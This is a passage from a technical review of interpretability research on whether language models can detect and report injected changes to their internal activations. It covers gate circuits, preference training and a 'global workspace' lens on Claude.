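| Ferrara | Altered layer 16 | Did your computation change? | AUROC 0.482 (guessing: 0.5) |

Model size cannot explain these differences. It may matter for the harder task of both reporting an injection and naming the concept. Positive results on that task come mainly from Claude models and from open models with at least 27 billion parameters, and all the models Ferrara tested were smaller than that.

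The layer where the injection is made probably matters a great deal. Ferrara's main test altered layer 16, where *Detecting the Disturbance* would also predict failure for Llama, since Llama could not locate injections from layer 11 onwards. Ferrara's wider tests on three models started at layer 8. Fornasiere and colleagues got slightly better results disturbing only the first third of the layers than disturbing all of them. In OLMo, moving the injection from layer 0 to layer 6 reduced the model's accuracy from 89.6% to 37.7%, though a probe could still find the altered sentence 83.1% of the time. Lindsey's best results came from injections about two-thirds of the way through Claude, but that task also required the model to name the concept, and early layers may not represent concepts well enough for that.

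Detection also depends on the strength of the injection. Rubin and colleagues estimate that the injected vector Llama located in 88% of trials was about twice as long as a typical activation vector. A weaker injection might be too faint to detect, and a much stronger one can stop the model from answering at all.

A yes-or-no question is also a harder test than a choice between sentences, even if the model has the same information. Suppose an injection adds 1 point to the score of the correct answer. That is enough to put the right sentence number first if all ten start almost level, but if "no" starts 4 points ahead of "yes", the model will still say "no" every time. A model biased towards "no" can therefore fail the yes-or-no test and pass the sentence test, as Olmo3.1-32B roughly did in the experiments with noise and dropout.

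The prompt and the scoring also affect the result. Singh and colleagues reproduced Lindsey's result in Qwen3-32B with only one of their two prompt wordings. Ferrara's models had to answer in a fixed data format, and some often failed to. Leaving out those replies gave a pooled d′ of 0.004, while counting them as no evidence of a change gave −0.12, because altered runs produced more unusable replies. Neither figure suggests detection, but the difference between them shows how easily a scoring rule can create a small effect.

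### How much access an anomaly detector has

One reply to all of these criticisms is that detecting an internal anomaly is already a limited form of access. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* defends this view and compares the models to the people Nisbett and Wilson described. On this view, the model does detect that something in its processing is unusual, but makes up what it was. Similarly, people can feel unwell without being able to tell whether they are hungry, feverish or worried.

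The reply is strong where researchers have ruled out a push towards answering "yes". Even Singh and colleagues accept that injection experiments meet the condition of privileged access by design. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a chain of internal steps between an injection and the answer, and presents it as evidence of genuine anomaly detection.

Singh and colleagues' remaining objection is that the anomaly signal may be only a tripwire, like their rule about overlong vectors, and not a representation of the model's own processing. They suggest that responding to many kinds of abnormality would be one sign of a real monitor, and the models do respond to injected concepts, dropout and noise. But they may not use the same mechanism for all three. The base version of Olmo3.1-32B could already locate dropout and noise better than chance, whereas *Mechanisms of Introspective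 Awareness* found a circuit for detecting injected concepts that was absent from the base model it studied.

The signal might also indicate only that the text is odd. Models learn in training to recognise odd sentences, such as "The squirrel gathers parliament", and a disturbance could make an ordinary sentence register as odd in the same way. The model's report that something was unusual would then be correct, but the signal would not show whether the cause was in the words or in the model's own processing. The tests of sentence probability by Fornasiere and colleagues count against a simple version of this explanation in most of their models. A more direct test would present an ordinary sentence with disturbed activations and an odd sentence with normal ones, and ask the model which sentence's activations the researchers had disturbed.

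## The circuits that turn an internal change into a report

When a model correctly reports an injection, some chain of components must carry the effect from the altered layer to the first word of the answer. Ferrara places the failure of smaller models somewhere along this chain, because their activations contained information about the change that was missing from their reports. In models that can report a change, two studies trace the chain by altering one group of components at a time and checking whether the report changes.

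### A default "No"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* mainly concerns Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers. The researchers injected 500 concepts at layer 37, ran 100 trials for each, and asked Lindsey's question about injected thoughts. Gemma reported an injection in 38% of trials on average, but the rate varied widely between concepts. It detected "garlic" every time but never detected 63 of the concepts, including "silk". It did best on concrete, distinctive things, whereas Claude Opus 4.1 had done best on abstract nouns.

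Gemma raised no false alarms in the main experiment, where the question began with a trial number from "Trial 1" to "Trial 10". When the researchers tried numbers outside this range, "Trial 30" reliably led Gemma to report a thought about apples that nobody had injected.

To find the layers involved, they replaced the output of one layer's small network in runs with an injection with its average output from runs without one. The network in layer 45 mattered most, and replacing its output cut detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. It was also the only component whose output clearly made Gemma more likely to report an injection when copied from an injected run into an ordinary one. Replacing the output of a whole attention layer made little difference.

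They then broke these networks down with transcoders. A transcoder is a separately trained network that imitates one layer's small network using a dictionary of features, much as a sparse autoencoder does for activations. Each feature adds a direction **w** to the residual stream. If **u** is the vector that the model's final step uses to score a word, then

score = activation × **w** · (**u**(Yes) − **u**(No))

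measures how strongly a feature directly pushes the answer towards "Yes" or "No". A feature with an activation of 200 and a product of −0.02 scores −4, which is a push of 4 points towards "No".

The researchers took the 200 features with the most negative scores and called them gates. The top gate, in layer 45, is also active in ordinary text around an emphatic no, as in "oh no" or "say no". In the injection experiment, it is most active without an injection and becomes less active as the injection gets stronger.

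Resetting the gates in injected runs to their values from runs without an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the suppressed values from injected runs into ordinary runs made Gemma wrongly report an injection in up to 25.1% of trials. The 200 features that most favoured "Yes" had almost no effect in either test. Gemma therefore seems to answer "Yes" mainly because the injection switches off a default "No".

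### Many weak signals

The top gate becomes less active whichever way the injection pushes the activations. A transcoder feature cannot do this alone, because it outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if that sum is negative. As an injection moves the activations along a line, its output can rise or fall, but it cannot peak in the middle. The gate therefore needs input from earlier features that have already responded to the injection.

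Suppose x is the size of an injection along some direction, with negative numbers for the opposite direction. One early feature computes c₁ = max(0, x) and another computes c₂ = max(0, −x). The gate then computes

g = max(0, 10 − 2c₁ − 2c₂).

Without an injection, g is 10. It falls to 4 when x is 3 or −3, and to 0 when x is 5 or −5.

The researchers call features that act as c₁ and c₂ evidence carriers. They looked for features that become more active as the injection gets stronger and whose output lowers the gates, and found several hundred thousand, concentrated in the layers just after the injection. Some respond to particular content, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to an injection of "granite". Others respond to many concepts, including some that are normally active on interjections in informal writing.

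Resetting the carriers to their values without an injection roughly doubled the top gate's activity, which is unsurprising because the researchers had selected the carriers for their effect on the gates. The effect on Gemma's answer is better evidence, since resetting about 441,000 carriers cut detection from 38.6% to 13.8%. No small group of carriers had much effect.

This account has gaps. When the researchers copied all the carriers' values from injected runs into ordinary ones, Gemma reported an injection only about 10.5% of the time, less than half as often as when they copied the gates directly. Something else must help suppress the gates, perhaps attention, whose role the researchers say is unclear. The top gate's activity also correlates only weakly with detection (−0.23), so it does little to explain why Gemma detects "trees" in 97% of trials and "monuments" in none.

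A second method also identified the top gate. It uses the chain rule to divide the total effect of injection strength s on the answer score L among the features, each with activation A:

∂L/∂s = Σ (∂L/∂A) · (∂A/∂s).

If one more unit of injection strength lowers a gate's activation by 300, and each unit of that activation lowers the score for "Yes" by 0.01, the gate's contribution is to raise that score by 3. When "bread" was injected, food-related and general features both affected the same layer-45 gate.

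Naming the concept depends on partly different components from detecting it. To test naming alone, the researchers started Gemma's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought and let it supply the concept, which it did correctly 57.7% of the time. Resetting the gates reduced detection by about three-quarters but naming by only a fifth. Detection worked best with injections in the middle layers, and naming with injections in later layers. According to a summary of *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, stronger injections improve naming even in base models. The separation is not complete, since resetting the carriers also lowered naming to 38.3%.

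### More than one direction

A simpler explanation would be that some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that makes the model say "Yes". To test this, the researchers divided the concepts into 242 that Gemma detected in at least 32% of trials and 258 that it detected less often. They took the direction between the two groups' average vectors and split each concept vector into a part along this direction and a remainder.

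If only this direction mattered, exchanging the parts along it between the two groups should reverse the results, and exchanging the remainders should do nothing. Both exchanges had similar effects:

| Detection rate | Often-detected concepts | Rarely detected concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Original vector | 66.1% | 8.8% |
| Part along the direction exchanged | 39.0% | 34.2% |
| Remainder exchanged | 44.4% | 32.8% |

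In another test, they took pairs of concepts, A and B, and injected first A − B and then B − A. If a "Yes" required a large enough positive value along a single direction, at most one of the two injections could produce it, because reversing a vector changes a value of 3 to −3. Yet Gemma detected both injections in 23.3% of pairs of often-detected concepts and 3.2% of pairs of rarely detected ones.

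A rule that responded only to the length of the injected vector would also pass this second test, because A − B and B − A are equally long. But length poorly predicts which concepts Gemma detects, with a correlation of about −0.15.

The single direction still explains 31% of the variation in detection rates between concepts, compared with 44% for the full concept vectors and 62% for the features active after the injection. It also seems related to assertiveness. When the researchers added it to Gemma's activations during ordinary conversations, the replies became more enthusiastic and less cautious. Some of the detections may therefore come from concepts that make Gemma more assertive.

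These tests also don't rule out that injections weaken "No" as an answer to any question. The top gate is active around many kinds of negative answer, and injections in many directions suppress it. The researchers consider their findings hard to reconcile with a general push towards "Yes". Measuring the gates while Gemma answers an unrelated question whose correct answer is no would test this more directly. If an injection suppresses them just as much then, the circuit is not specific to reports about internal states.

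### What preference training adds

The base version of Gemma reported an injection in 42.3% of control trials and about 40% of injected ones, so its answers did not indicate whether an injection had occurred. To find when this changes, the researchers tested versions of OLMo-3.1-32B from successive stages of training. False alarms were still common after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. They fell to almost zero only after direct preference optimisation (DPO), and the model still detected some injections correctly.

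DPO uses pairs of replies to the same prompt x, a preferred one y⁺ and a worse one y⁻. Its loss is

−log σ(β[log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))]),

where π gives the model's probabilities, π₀ gives those of a frozen copy from before this training, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the preferred reply over the worse one more strongly than the copy does.

The researchers then gave the supervised version of OLMo several kinds of further training, all based on the same 5,000 pairs. They subtracted the false-alarm rate from the detection rate:

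| Further training | Detection minus false alarms (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| Imitating the preferred replies | −13.5 |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | −15.6 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without the frozen copy | +12.8 |
| A different loss that also compares the two replies | +14.3 |
| DPO with the preferences randomly shuffled | +0.6 |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

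Comparing better and worse replies therefore seems to matter more than the exact loss or the text of the good replies. Strong injections can make a model incoherent, and the grading counted incoherent replies as failures to detect, which may partly explain the negative scores.

The subject of the training data mattered less. Training on a single type of data always gave a positive score, from 3.8 points for safety examples to 14.9 for multilingual ones, so OLMo was evidently not just learning from examples about its own activations. The researchers don't know why preference training has this effect. One possibility is that comparing replies penalises unsupported claims, which imitation doesn't do directly, so the model learns to say "Yes" only when something supports it.

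DPO is probably not the whole explanation. Applying it to the base version of Gemma gave a best result of 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for Google's finished model.

In a forum comment on the study, Frank suggests that preference training connects representations the model already has to its answer, rather than creating introspection from scratch. The experiments by Rubin and colleagues and by Fornasiere and colleagues fit this, because base versions of OLMo could already locate a disturbance when they had to choose between sentences. Preference training may mainly teach the model when to answer "Yes".

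The evidence from inside Gemma's base model is harder to interpret. The gates' characteristic response was much weaker there, but the researchers measured it with transcoders trained on the finished model, which may describe the base model poorly. Their tests of whole layers, which did not use transcoders, also found no special role for layer 45. But the base model could not tell injected runs from ordinary ones, so there was no successful detection to trace.

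Tests with the default prompt still understate the finished model's ability, since the researchers found ways to raise detection substantially with few or no extra false alarms. *Latent Introspection* cites the study as evidence that post-training weakens the signal in a model's last layers. Post-training may therefore make reports of an injection more reliable while also discouraging them.

### Whether to report and what to report

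*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* tested three smaller models on a localisation task, in which they named which of ten labelled words an injection had altered, or answered "none". The injection affected only one word, so attention had to carry information about it to the end of the prompt, where the answer forms. The study looked for the attention heads that carry this information.

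They first examined the activations at the end of the prompt, layer by layer. Trials in which the model would name a position became distinguishable from "none" trials in the middle layers. Information about which position they had altered emerged later, rising sharply at layer 24 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. They therefore searched the middle layers for heads that affect whether the model reports a change, and the later layer for heads that affect which position it names.

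For the first search, the experimenters trained a selector to pick 32 heads, about 3–4% of each model's total. It picked the heads that most favoured the answer "none" when their outputs in injected runs were replaced with those from ordinary runs. In Gemma-3-12B, this replacement raised "none" answers from 24% to 81%, close to the 88% in ordinary runs. A second selector picked heads for the reverse test, in which copying their outputs from injected runs into ordinary ones raised position answers from 12% to 63%. Random sets of 32 heads from the same layers had smaller effects on validation data. The experimenters call the selected heads gate heads, but the two sets shared only 16 to 18 of their 32 heads, so neither list is definitive.

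For the second search, they replaced one head at a time and measured how many correct answers the model lost. In each model, one or two heads in the later layer stood out. These router heads attend to the token just after the altered word. When the experimenters forced these heads to attend to the token after a different word, the model named that other position in 63% of trials for Qwen, 70% for Llama-3.1-8B and 36% for Gemma.

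In the most informative test, they copied the two groups from different runs. They began with a run in which they had altered nothing. Into it they copied gate-head outputs from a run with an injection at, say, position 3, and router-head outputs from a run with an injection at position 7. The answers mostly followed the router heads:

| Share of all trials | Position from router heads | Position from gate heads | Each other position, on average | "None" |
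|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.0% | 2.9% | 1.1% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.8% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 26% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40.1% | 4.9% | 2.0% | 39% |

When the models named a position, it was the one from the router heads about three-quarters of the time for Qwen, two-thirds for Gemma and half for Llama. Llama named the position from the gate heads slightly less often than an average unrelated position, so its gate heads seem to contribute almost nothing to the choice.

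The router heads had little effect without the gate heads. In ordinary runs of Gemma, copying only the router outputs left position answers at 10%, about the normal false-alarm rate, while copying only the gate outputs raised them to 43%. In injected runs with the gate heads reset, Gemma answered "none" 74% of the time even though the router heads still supplied a position.

### Substituted words and random directions

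The injected vectors were very large, three to six times as long as the original activation. As in the experiment by Rubin and colleagues, the model might therefore be responding to a word it can no longer read, or reading the injected concept as a different word.

To test the second possibility, the experimenters left the activations alone and replaced the word in the prompt with the name of the concept. The models named the replaced position in at most 11% of trials, no more consistently than when the new word was random. This shows that an injection has a different effect from swapping the word. It doesn't show much about whether the models can notice odd words, because "none" was the correct answer and the new word may not look odd in a list of ten.

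To test the first possibility, they injected random directions of the same length as the concept vectors. On the same version of the task, accuracy was 0.8% for Qwen, 6.7% for Llama and 0% for Gemma, compared with 48%, 72% and 84% for concept vectors. The models named a position no more often than they did without an injection. A random vector of this length should also overwhelm the original word, so losing the word is not enough to cause a report.

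The experimenters conclude that the models do not respond to every large disturbance. This is convincing for their task, but the comparison favours concepts because they tuned the injections to concept vectors and kept only those the models located best. Qwen located a sample of low-ranked concepts only 1.7% of the time, so a meaningful direction is not enough for a model to locate an injection either. Fornasiere and colleagues found that models could locate random noise, though they disturbed a whole sentence and asked the models to choose between two sentences.

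Differences in how the gate heads read an injection could explain both failures. An attention head computes a query at the position it is writing to and a key at every position it can read. Its score for each position is the dot product of the query and that position's key, divided by a constant. The position's attention weight is proportional to e raised to that score. For concepts that Qwen located well, an injection raised the average score at the right position by 1.70, which multiplies its weight by about 5.5 relative to a position with an unchanged score. For the low-ranked concepts, the score rose by only 0.32, which multiplies the relative weight by about 1.4.

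The difference came mostly from the direction of the change. For the well-located concepts, the main change in Qwen's keys was only 1.22 times as large, but the query picked up 1.80 times as much of it. A large change can therefore go unreported because no head reads along its direction. That would also explain the results for random vectors, which are nearly perpendicular to almost any given direction in a high-dimensional space.

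### Fitting the two accounts together

Both accounts describe a default answer of "no" or "none" that an injection must overcome, and separate machinery for the details of the report. But "gate" means something different in each. In Gemma-3-27B, the gates are features that produce the "No", and the injection suppresses them. In the smaller models, the gate heads carry the effect of the injection to the end of the prompt, where it makes a report more likely. These heads are closer in function to the evidence carriers than to Gemma's gates.

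The studies also differ on attention. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found no attention head that mattered much on its own, whereas in the ten-word task, replacing one or two router heads noticeably reduced the smaller models' accuracy. The difference between the tasks probably explains this. Under Lindsey's procedure, the injection continues into the reply, so the change is already present where the answer forms. In the ten-word task, attention had to move information about the change there before the model could answer.

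*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* criticises the use of transcoders because they are trained separately to imitate the model, so their features may not match its own computation. The layer 45 result avoids this problem because the researchers replaced that layer's actual output. The newer study is limited in a different way, since it examines only attention heads. The two studies have no models in common, so Gemma-3-12B may also have features like the gates in the larger Gemma, and its gate heads may act on them.

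### A monitor or an alarm

Singh and colleagues count a report as introspective only if it comes from a representation about another representation, and none of the components found so far clearly meets that condition. The top gate in Gemma-3-27B is active around the word "no" in ordinary text. Many of the carriers represent geology, astronomy or conversational style. Together, they could detect an injection by adding up many small changes, without any one of them representing that Gemma's state is abnormal.

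The best candidate for such a representation is a signal at layer 45. The researchers recomputed the average difference between often-detected and rarely detected concepts from activations at that layer, then added it during ordinary conversations. Gemma's replies expressed much more surprise and were also more assertive. Adding the original difference at layer 37 had made them more assertive but had not increased the surprise. The layers in between therefore seem to compute something like novelty. This signal would represent Gemma's own state only if it were about the processing and not just about surprising content.

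*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* argues that its circuit supports a functional form of metacognition. When the gate heads were reset, supplying the router heads with a position was not enough to produce an answer. This rules out the most direct route, in which the injection translates straight into a position label. But having two stages does not give a system a representation of its own state. A burglar alarm can have one circuit that sounds the siren and another that displays the room number, and disconnecting the first will silence the alarm even if the second still displays the right room.

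Any question with a "none" option may require a similar division of labour. If someone asks which of ten words is misspelled, a model has to determine whether any of them is, as well as which one. The experimenters compare router heads to retrieval heads, which find a relevant passage in a long prompt. Repeating the crossed patching on a spelling task would show whether the same heads are involved. If they are, the models are probably using ordinary search machinery on an unusual target. Frank also predicts that interventions on the circuit for reporting injections should transfer to other circuits that route content.

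Even a dedicated detector of injections might not help a model monitor its normal states. The forum post *Response to Introspective Awareness Research* compares assuming that it would to tapping someone on the shoulder and concluding that they can also feel their own heartbeat.

Adding a single trained vector to Gemma-3-27B's activations raised its detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points without any false alarms. But Gemma became worse at recognising replies that someone else had written for it, and the share it recognised fell from 36.3% to 16.1%. That share should have risen if the vector had strengthened a general monitor. The training may have caused some of the decline, because it taught Gemma to give short, assertive answers, and a more assertive model may be quicker to claim any text as its own.

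## Which internal contents a model can put into words

The injection experiments tested whether a model can report something researchers had put into its activations. They did not show how much a model can report of the states that arise in ordinary use. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) examined this, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that only a small part of a model's activations is available for report.

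The idea comes from global workspace theory, an account of the brain in which many specialised processes work separately and a small amount of information is broadcast to all of them. People can talk about and reason with the broadcast information, but not the rest. The study takes no position on whether models experience anything.

### From a small change to a list of words

The method, called the Jacobian lens, starts from a small change δ to the residual stream vector **h** at layer ℓ and position t. The later layers carry the change forward, so it alters the final vector at that position and, through attention, at later positions t′. If δ is small enough, doubling it roughly doubles the effect, and a matrix called the Jacobian describes the relationship:

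change in **h**(final, t′) ≈ [∂**h**(final, t′) / ∂**h**(ℓ, t)] · δ.

Each entry of the matrix shows how much one number in the earlier vector affects one number in the final vector. An entry of 2 means that raising the earlier number by 0.01 raises the final one by 0.02. Multiplying the change in the final vector by W, the matrix that the model uses to score words in its last step, gives the approximate change in every word's score.

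On a single prompt, this calculation reflects both the words a direction generally makes the model more likely to say and the direction's role in that particular prompt. When a model is working out how many legs a spider has, strengthening its representation of "spider" may raise the scores of both "spider" and "8". Suppose that in each of ten prompts, the same strengthening adds 1 point to "spider" and 3 points to that prompt's answer, such as "8" or "silk", which is different each time. Averaged over the ten prompts, "spider" still gains 1 point, but each answer gains only 0.3.

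Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged the Jacobian over 1,000 samples of ordinary text, and within each sample over every position t and every t′ from t onwards:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂**h**(final, t′) / ∂**h**(ℓ, t).

This gives one matrix per layer. To read an activation, they use the matrix in place of all the remaining layers and then score the words as the model normally would:

lens(**h**) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) **h**)).

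Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. If J(ℓ) left every vector unchanged, the formula would be the logit lens, which assumes that all layers represent words in the same way.

A readout is a ranked list of words for one position at one layer. For the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answers 49. At the last position, "21" ranked first a little over two-thirds of the way through the model, "42" somewhat later, and "49" only in the final layers. The intermediate results 21 and 42 appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Readouts from the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and those from the last few layers only predict the next word, so the study focuses on the layers in between.

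### A thin slice of the activations

At each layer, every token in the vocabulary has a lens vector, which is the direction that most directly raises that token's score in the readout. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combinations of lens vectors could probably produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that a weighted sum of at most k lens vectors can produce, with no negative weights and with k usually 25 or less.

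The limit on k restricts the J-space to a thin part of the activation space. For example, if three arrows on a sheet of paper point 120 degrees apart, combining two at a time can reach any point on the sheet, but using one at a time can reach only the points along three lines. The J-space lies in the same activation space as everything else. Any activation can be split into a J-space part, which is the nearest point in the J-space, and a remainder.

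At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 lens vectors were active beyond what chance would produce, and together they explained less than 10% of the variance in the activations. These vectors probably represent far fewer than 25 separate ideas. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the readouts at a time, and only one or two at any single layer. When the list came from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 words were in the readouts once Claude had read the first few, including ones it had not yet read. Claude was evidently representing the category through its members.

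### From soccer to rugby

In the simplest test of report, the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was high in the J-space readout just before Claude answered "Soccer". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, points out that the J-space could still be tracking Claude's processing without affecting it, as a scoreboard tracks a game.

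To test this, the researchers measured how much of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" lens vectors the activation contained, exchanged the two amounts and left everything else alone. If there had been 5 units of "Soccer" and 1 of "Rugby", there would now be 1 and 5. With the two vectors as the columns of a matrix V, and **c** as the two amounts, the change is

**h** ← **h** + V(swap(**c**) − **c**).

Claude then named rugby. The researchers repeated this with 14 categories, always swapping in a word that had not been among the model's ten most likely answers.

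They also tested whether other directions that represent the same concept would work as well. They built concept vectors by Lindsey's subtraction method and split each one into a J-space part, made of up to 16 lens vectors, and a remainder.

| What the researchers swapped | Share of the concept vector's variance | New word among the top five answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pure lens vectors | not applicable | 88% |
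| J-space part | 6–7% | 59% |
| Remainder | about 93% | 5% |

The large contrast overstates the effect of the J-space part at its natural size. That part has 6.5% of the variance, so it has only about a quarter of the vector's length (√0.065 ≈ 0.25). The researchers rescaled all the changes to the same size, which enlarged the J-space part almost four times as much as the remainder. The comparison therefore shows which kind of direction has more effect at equal strength.

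The remainder's small effect might also have passed through the J-space, if later layers used the remainder to work out the concept again. To check this, the researchers clamped the relevant lens coordinates at every position and layer, holding them at their values from an unaltered run. The remainder's effect then fell to zero.

The researchers found a similar pattern with a version of Lindsey's injection prompt in which Claude's reply already claimed to have detected a thought and Claude only had to name it. Without an injection, its most likely answer was "elephant", a word that had already appeared in the readout at a comma in the user's message. When the researchers injected the lens vector for "lightning" into that message, Claude named lightning, but the injection did not make it write the word earlier in its reply. J-space parts worked nearly as well as pure lens vectors, while remainders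 rarely worked even at several times the strength. Because the reply already claimed a detection, this experiment tests whether Claude can name the injected thought, not whether it noticed a change.

A small group of attention heads seems to carry the injected concept from the user's message to the reply. Gurnee and colleagues selected the 1% of heads in the middle layers that were best at copying lens vectors between positions. Disabling these heads cut reports of the injected concept from 54% to 9%, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers did not reduce them.

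### Whether the result is circular

The Jacobian lens selects directions by their effect on output words, so changing those directions unsurprisingly changes what a model says. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that some connection between the directions and verbal reports follows from how they built the lens.

The clamp has a related weakness in the last layers, where the lens vector for "Rugby" is almost the same as the direction the model uses to score that word. Holding the coordinate along that vector fixed there would keep the score of "Rugby" nearly unchanged, whatever route the information took through the middle layers. The remainder's effect could therefore have fallen to zero even if reports did not depend on the J-space in the middle layers. A clamp that stopped before the last layers would be a better test.

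Experiments are more convincing when the altered word is not the answer. Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" in the J-space, it answered "6", although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the matching answer in 70% of trials in Sonnet 4.5.

Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the model than swaps of the answer, as expected if Claude identifies the animal before it recalls the number of legs. This suggests that the "spider" swap wasn't just changing the answer directly, as it might if the lens vector for "spider" contained a little of "8".

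The researchers also found directions for the intermediate concepts without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways. Swapping the J-space parts of these directions changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts, while swapping the remainders did so in 28%. Clamping the intermediate concept's lens coordinates cut the remainders' effect to 6%. In the spider example, this clamp would hold "spider" fixed but leave "8" free to change, so it could not reduce the effect merely by blocking the answer. This is the best evidence that the J-space is more than a list of words the model is about to say.

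Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space a broadcast hub partly because the small networks in later layers amplify lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long raise a broader version of the circularity objection in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of commentaries that Anthropic invited. They argue that the stronger amplification may partly reflect how the vectors were selected, since a lens built from downstream effects will tend to find directions with large downstream effects.

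They accept that the study provides strong evidence for a privileged set of accessible representations, but they are less sure that these form a single stream with shared rules for what enters and where it goes. Representations used for arithmetic and for creative writing, for example, might each be accessible through separate mechanisms. The question remains open because Gurnee and colleagues have not identified what causes a representation to enter the J-space.

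Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internals of language models, suggests in the same collection why the lens should work. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts such as "basketball" before determining which of them it will need. Many later circuits may use a given fact, so representing it in one consistent direction helps. Some of those circuits will output the word itself, so the direction also raises the word's score.

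Nanda and two collaborators repeated parts of the study on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Swapping words in the J-space had a weak but positive effect on the model's reports. But on two-step factual questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy and used pairs, such as France and Paris, whose directions are closely related. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model. Nanda finds the overall case for some kind of working memory convincing, but the replication supports the J-space's role in the model's reports better than its role in reasoning.

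### Using a property without naming it

A model can use information that is not in the J-space. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage about past events and asked it to predict the next word. Claude continued in the past tense, so it must have used information about tense, but "past" never appeared among the top ten words in the readouts for the passage. When they asked beforehand when the events took place, "past" did appear in the readouts for the same passage.

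The information about tense was present in another form. In a separate test, the researchers trained a probe to detect the past tense and removed the probe's J-space part. On real past-tense sentences, the probe's reading rose by about six standard deviations, although "past" stayed far down the lens's list. Whether a model can report something therefore seems to depend on how it represents the information at that moment, so it can report the same fact after one question but not after another.

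A similar experiment tested whether this difference affects behaviour. Claude tracks how many characters are in a line so that it can break lines in the right place. When Claude was continuing a passage, no numbers appeared in the readouts, and swapping the lens vectors for counts in the forties with those for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and Claude answered "46". The same swap changed its answer to "65". When they asked for the first letter of the count, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S".

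A model may not use information even when it is in the J-space. "Spanish" appeared in the readouts both when Claude continued a Spanish passage and when it named the passage's language. Swapping it for "French" made Claude name French and, when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, give Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But Claude still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The researchers made the swap only in the question, so Claude could have taken the language of its continuation from the passage itself. It could have named the language from the passage too, but the swap changed its answer.

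Removing the ten most active lens vectors at each position, across a wide band of layers, had similarly selective effects. Accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero, while multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification were almost unaffected. The researchers kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next words, so they were not simply preventing the model from giving the answer.

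Linear probes often recover more about a model's likely errors than its stated confidence does, and these results suggest that this may be because the probes use information outside the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, propose testing whether the J-space contains a model's confidence, its detection of errors and the limits of its knowledge.

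### Citrus fruit and unwanted thoughts

The J-space also changes when a model follows an instruction to think about something. Lindsey had shown that Claude models could represent aquariums while copying an unrelated sentence. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think about citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", "orange" was the top word in the readout at several layers. In earlier layers, the readout included "fruit", "thinking" and "imagine". When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared first and "seven" appeared in later layers.

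Instructions to imagine something seem to affect mainly the J-space. When researchers told Claude to imagine that a piece of JavaScript code was written in Python, "python" rose in the readout. The output of a probe for real Python code, with the probe's J-space component removed, hardly changed. Claude had represented the imagined property with little change to how it represented the code itself.

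Most of the effect may come from just mentioning the concept. For concepts and sums, naming the target in the prompt put it at the top of a readout in most trials, and an instruction to focus on it added only a little. When Claude was told not to think about the target, it appeared there about as often as after a bare mention. Telling Claude that the target was irrelevant to the task kept it out more often, but it still appeared more than when the prompt didn't mention it. People have the same difficulty when told not to think about a white bear.

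Claude did slightly worse when it had to do two things at once. It represented citrus fruits and farm animals at the same token about as often as chance would predict. A concept and the answer to a sum rarely shared a token. The answer reached the top five in 95% of trials when Claude had only the sum, and in 72% when it also had a concept to think about.

### Concepts without a single word

Lens vectors exist only for single tokens, so a word that the model splits into several tokens has no vector. When the unspoken step in a question was "photosynthesis", the lens recovered only the fragment "phot". Concepts that need a whole phrase are even harder to capture. A readout also does not show how its words fit together, and Gurnee and colleagues could not interpret some readouts.

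This limitation may explain some of the failed swaps. The researchers swapped one item for another in questions about countries, months, animals and numbers. The answer changed to match in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of the 48 with numbers, whose lens vectors were only weakly active before the swap. Claude may represent small numbers outside the J-space, or among reportable contents that the lens cannot detect.

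The researchers developed a "template lens" to handle words of more than one token. For each word in a chosen list, they average the model's activations at the end of many passages that the word would naturally complete, then compare this average with those for other words. Swapping the "Tchaikovsky" template for the "Beethoven" one changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Unlike the original lens, the template lens worked about as well for words of several tokens as for single-token words. However, it sometimes shows the final answer too early and misses the steps before it.

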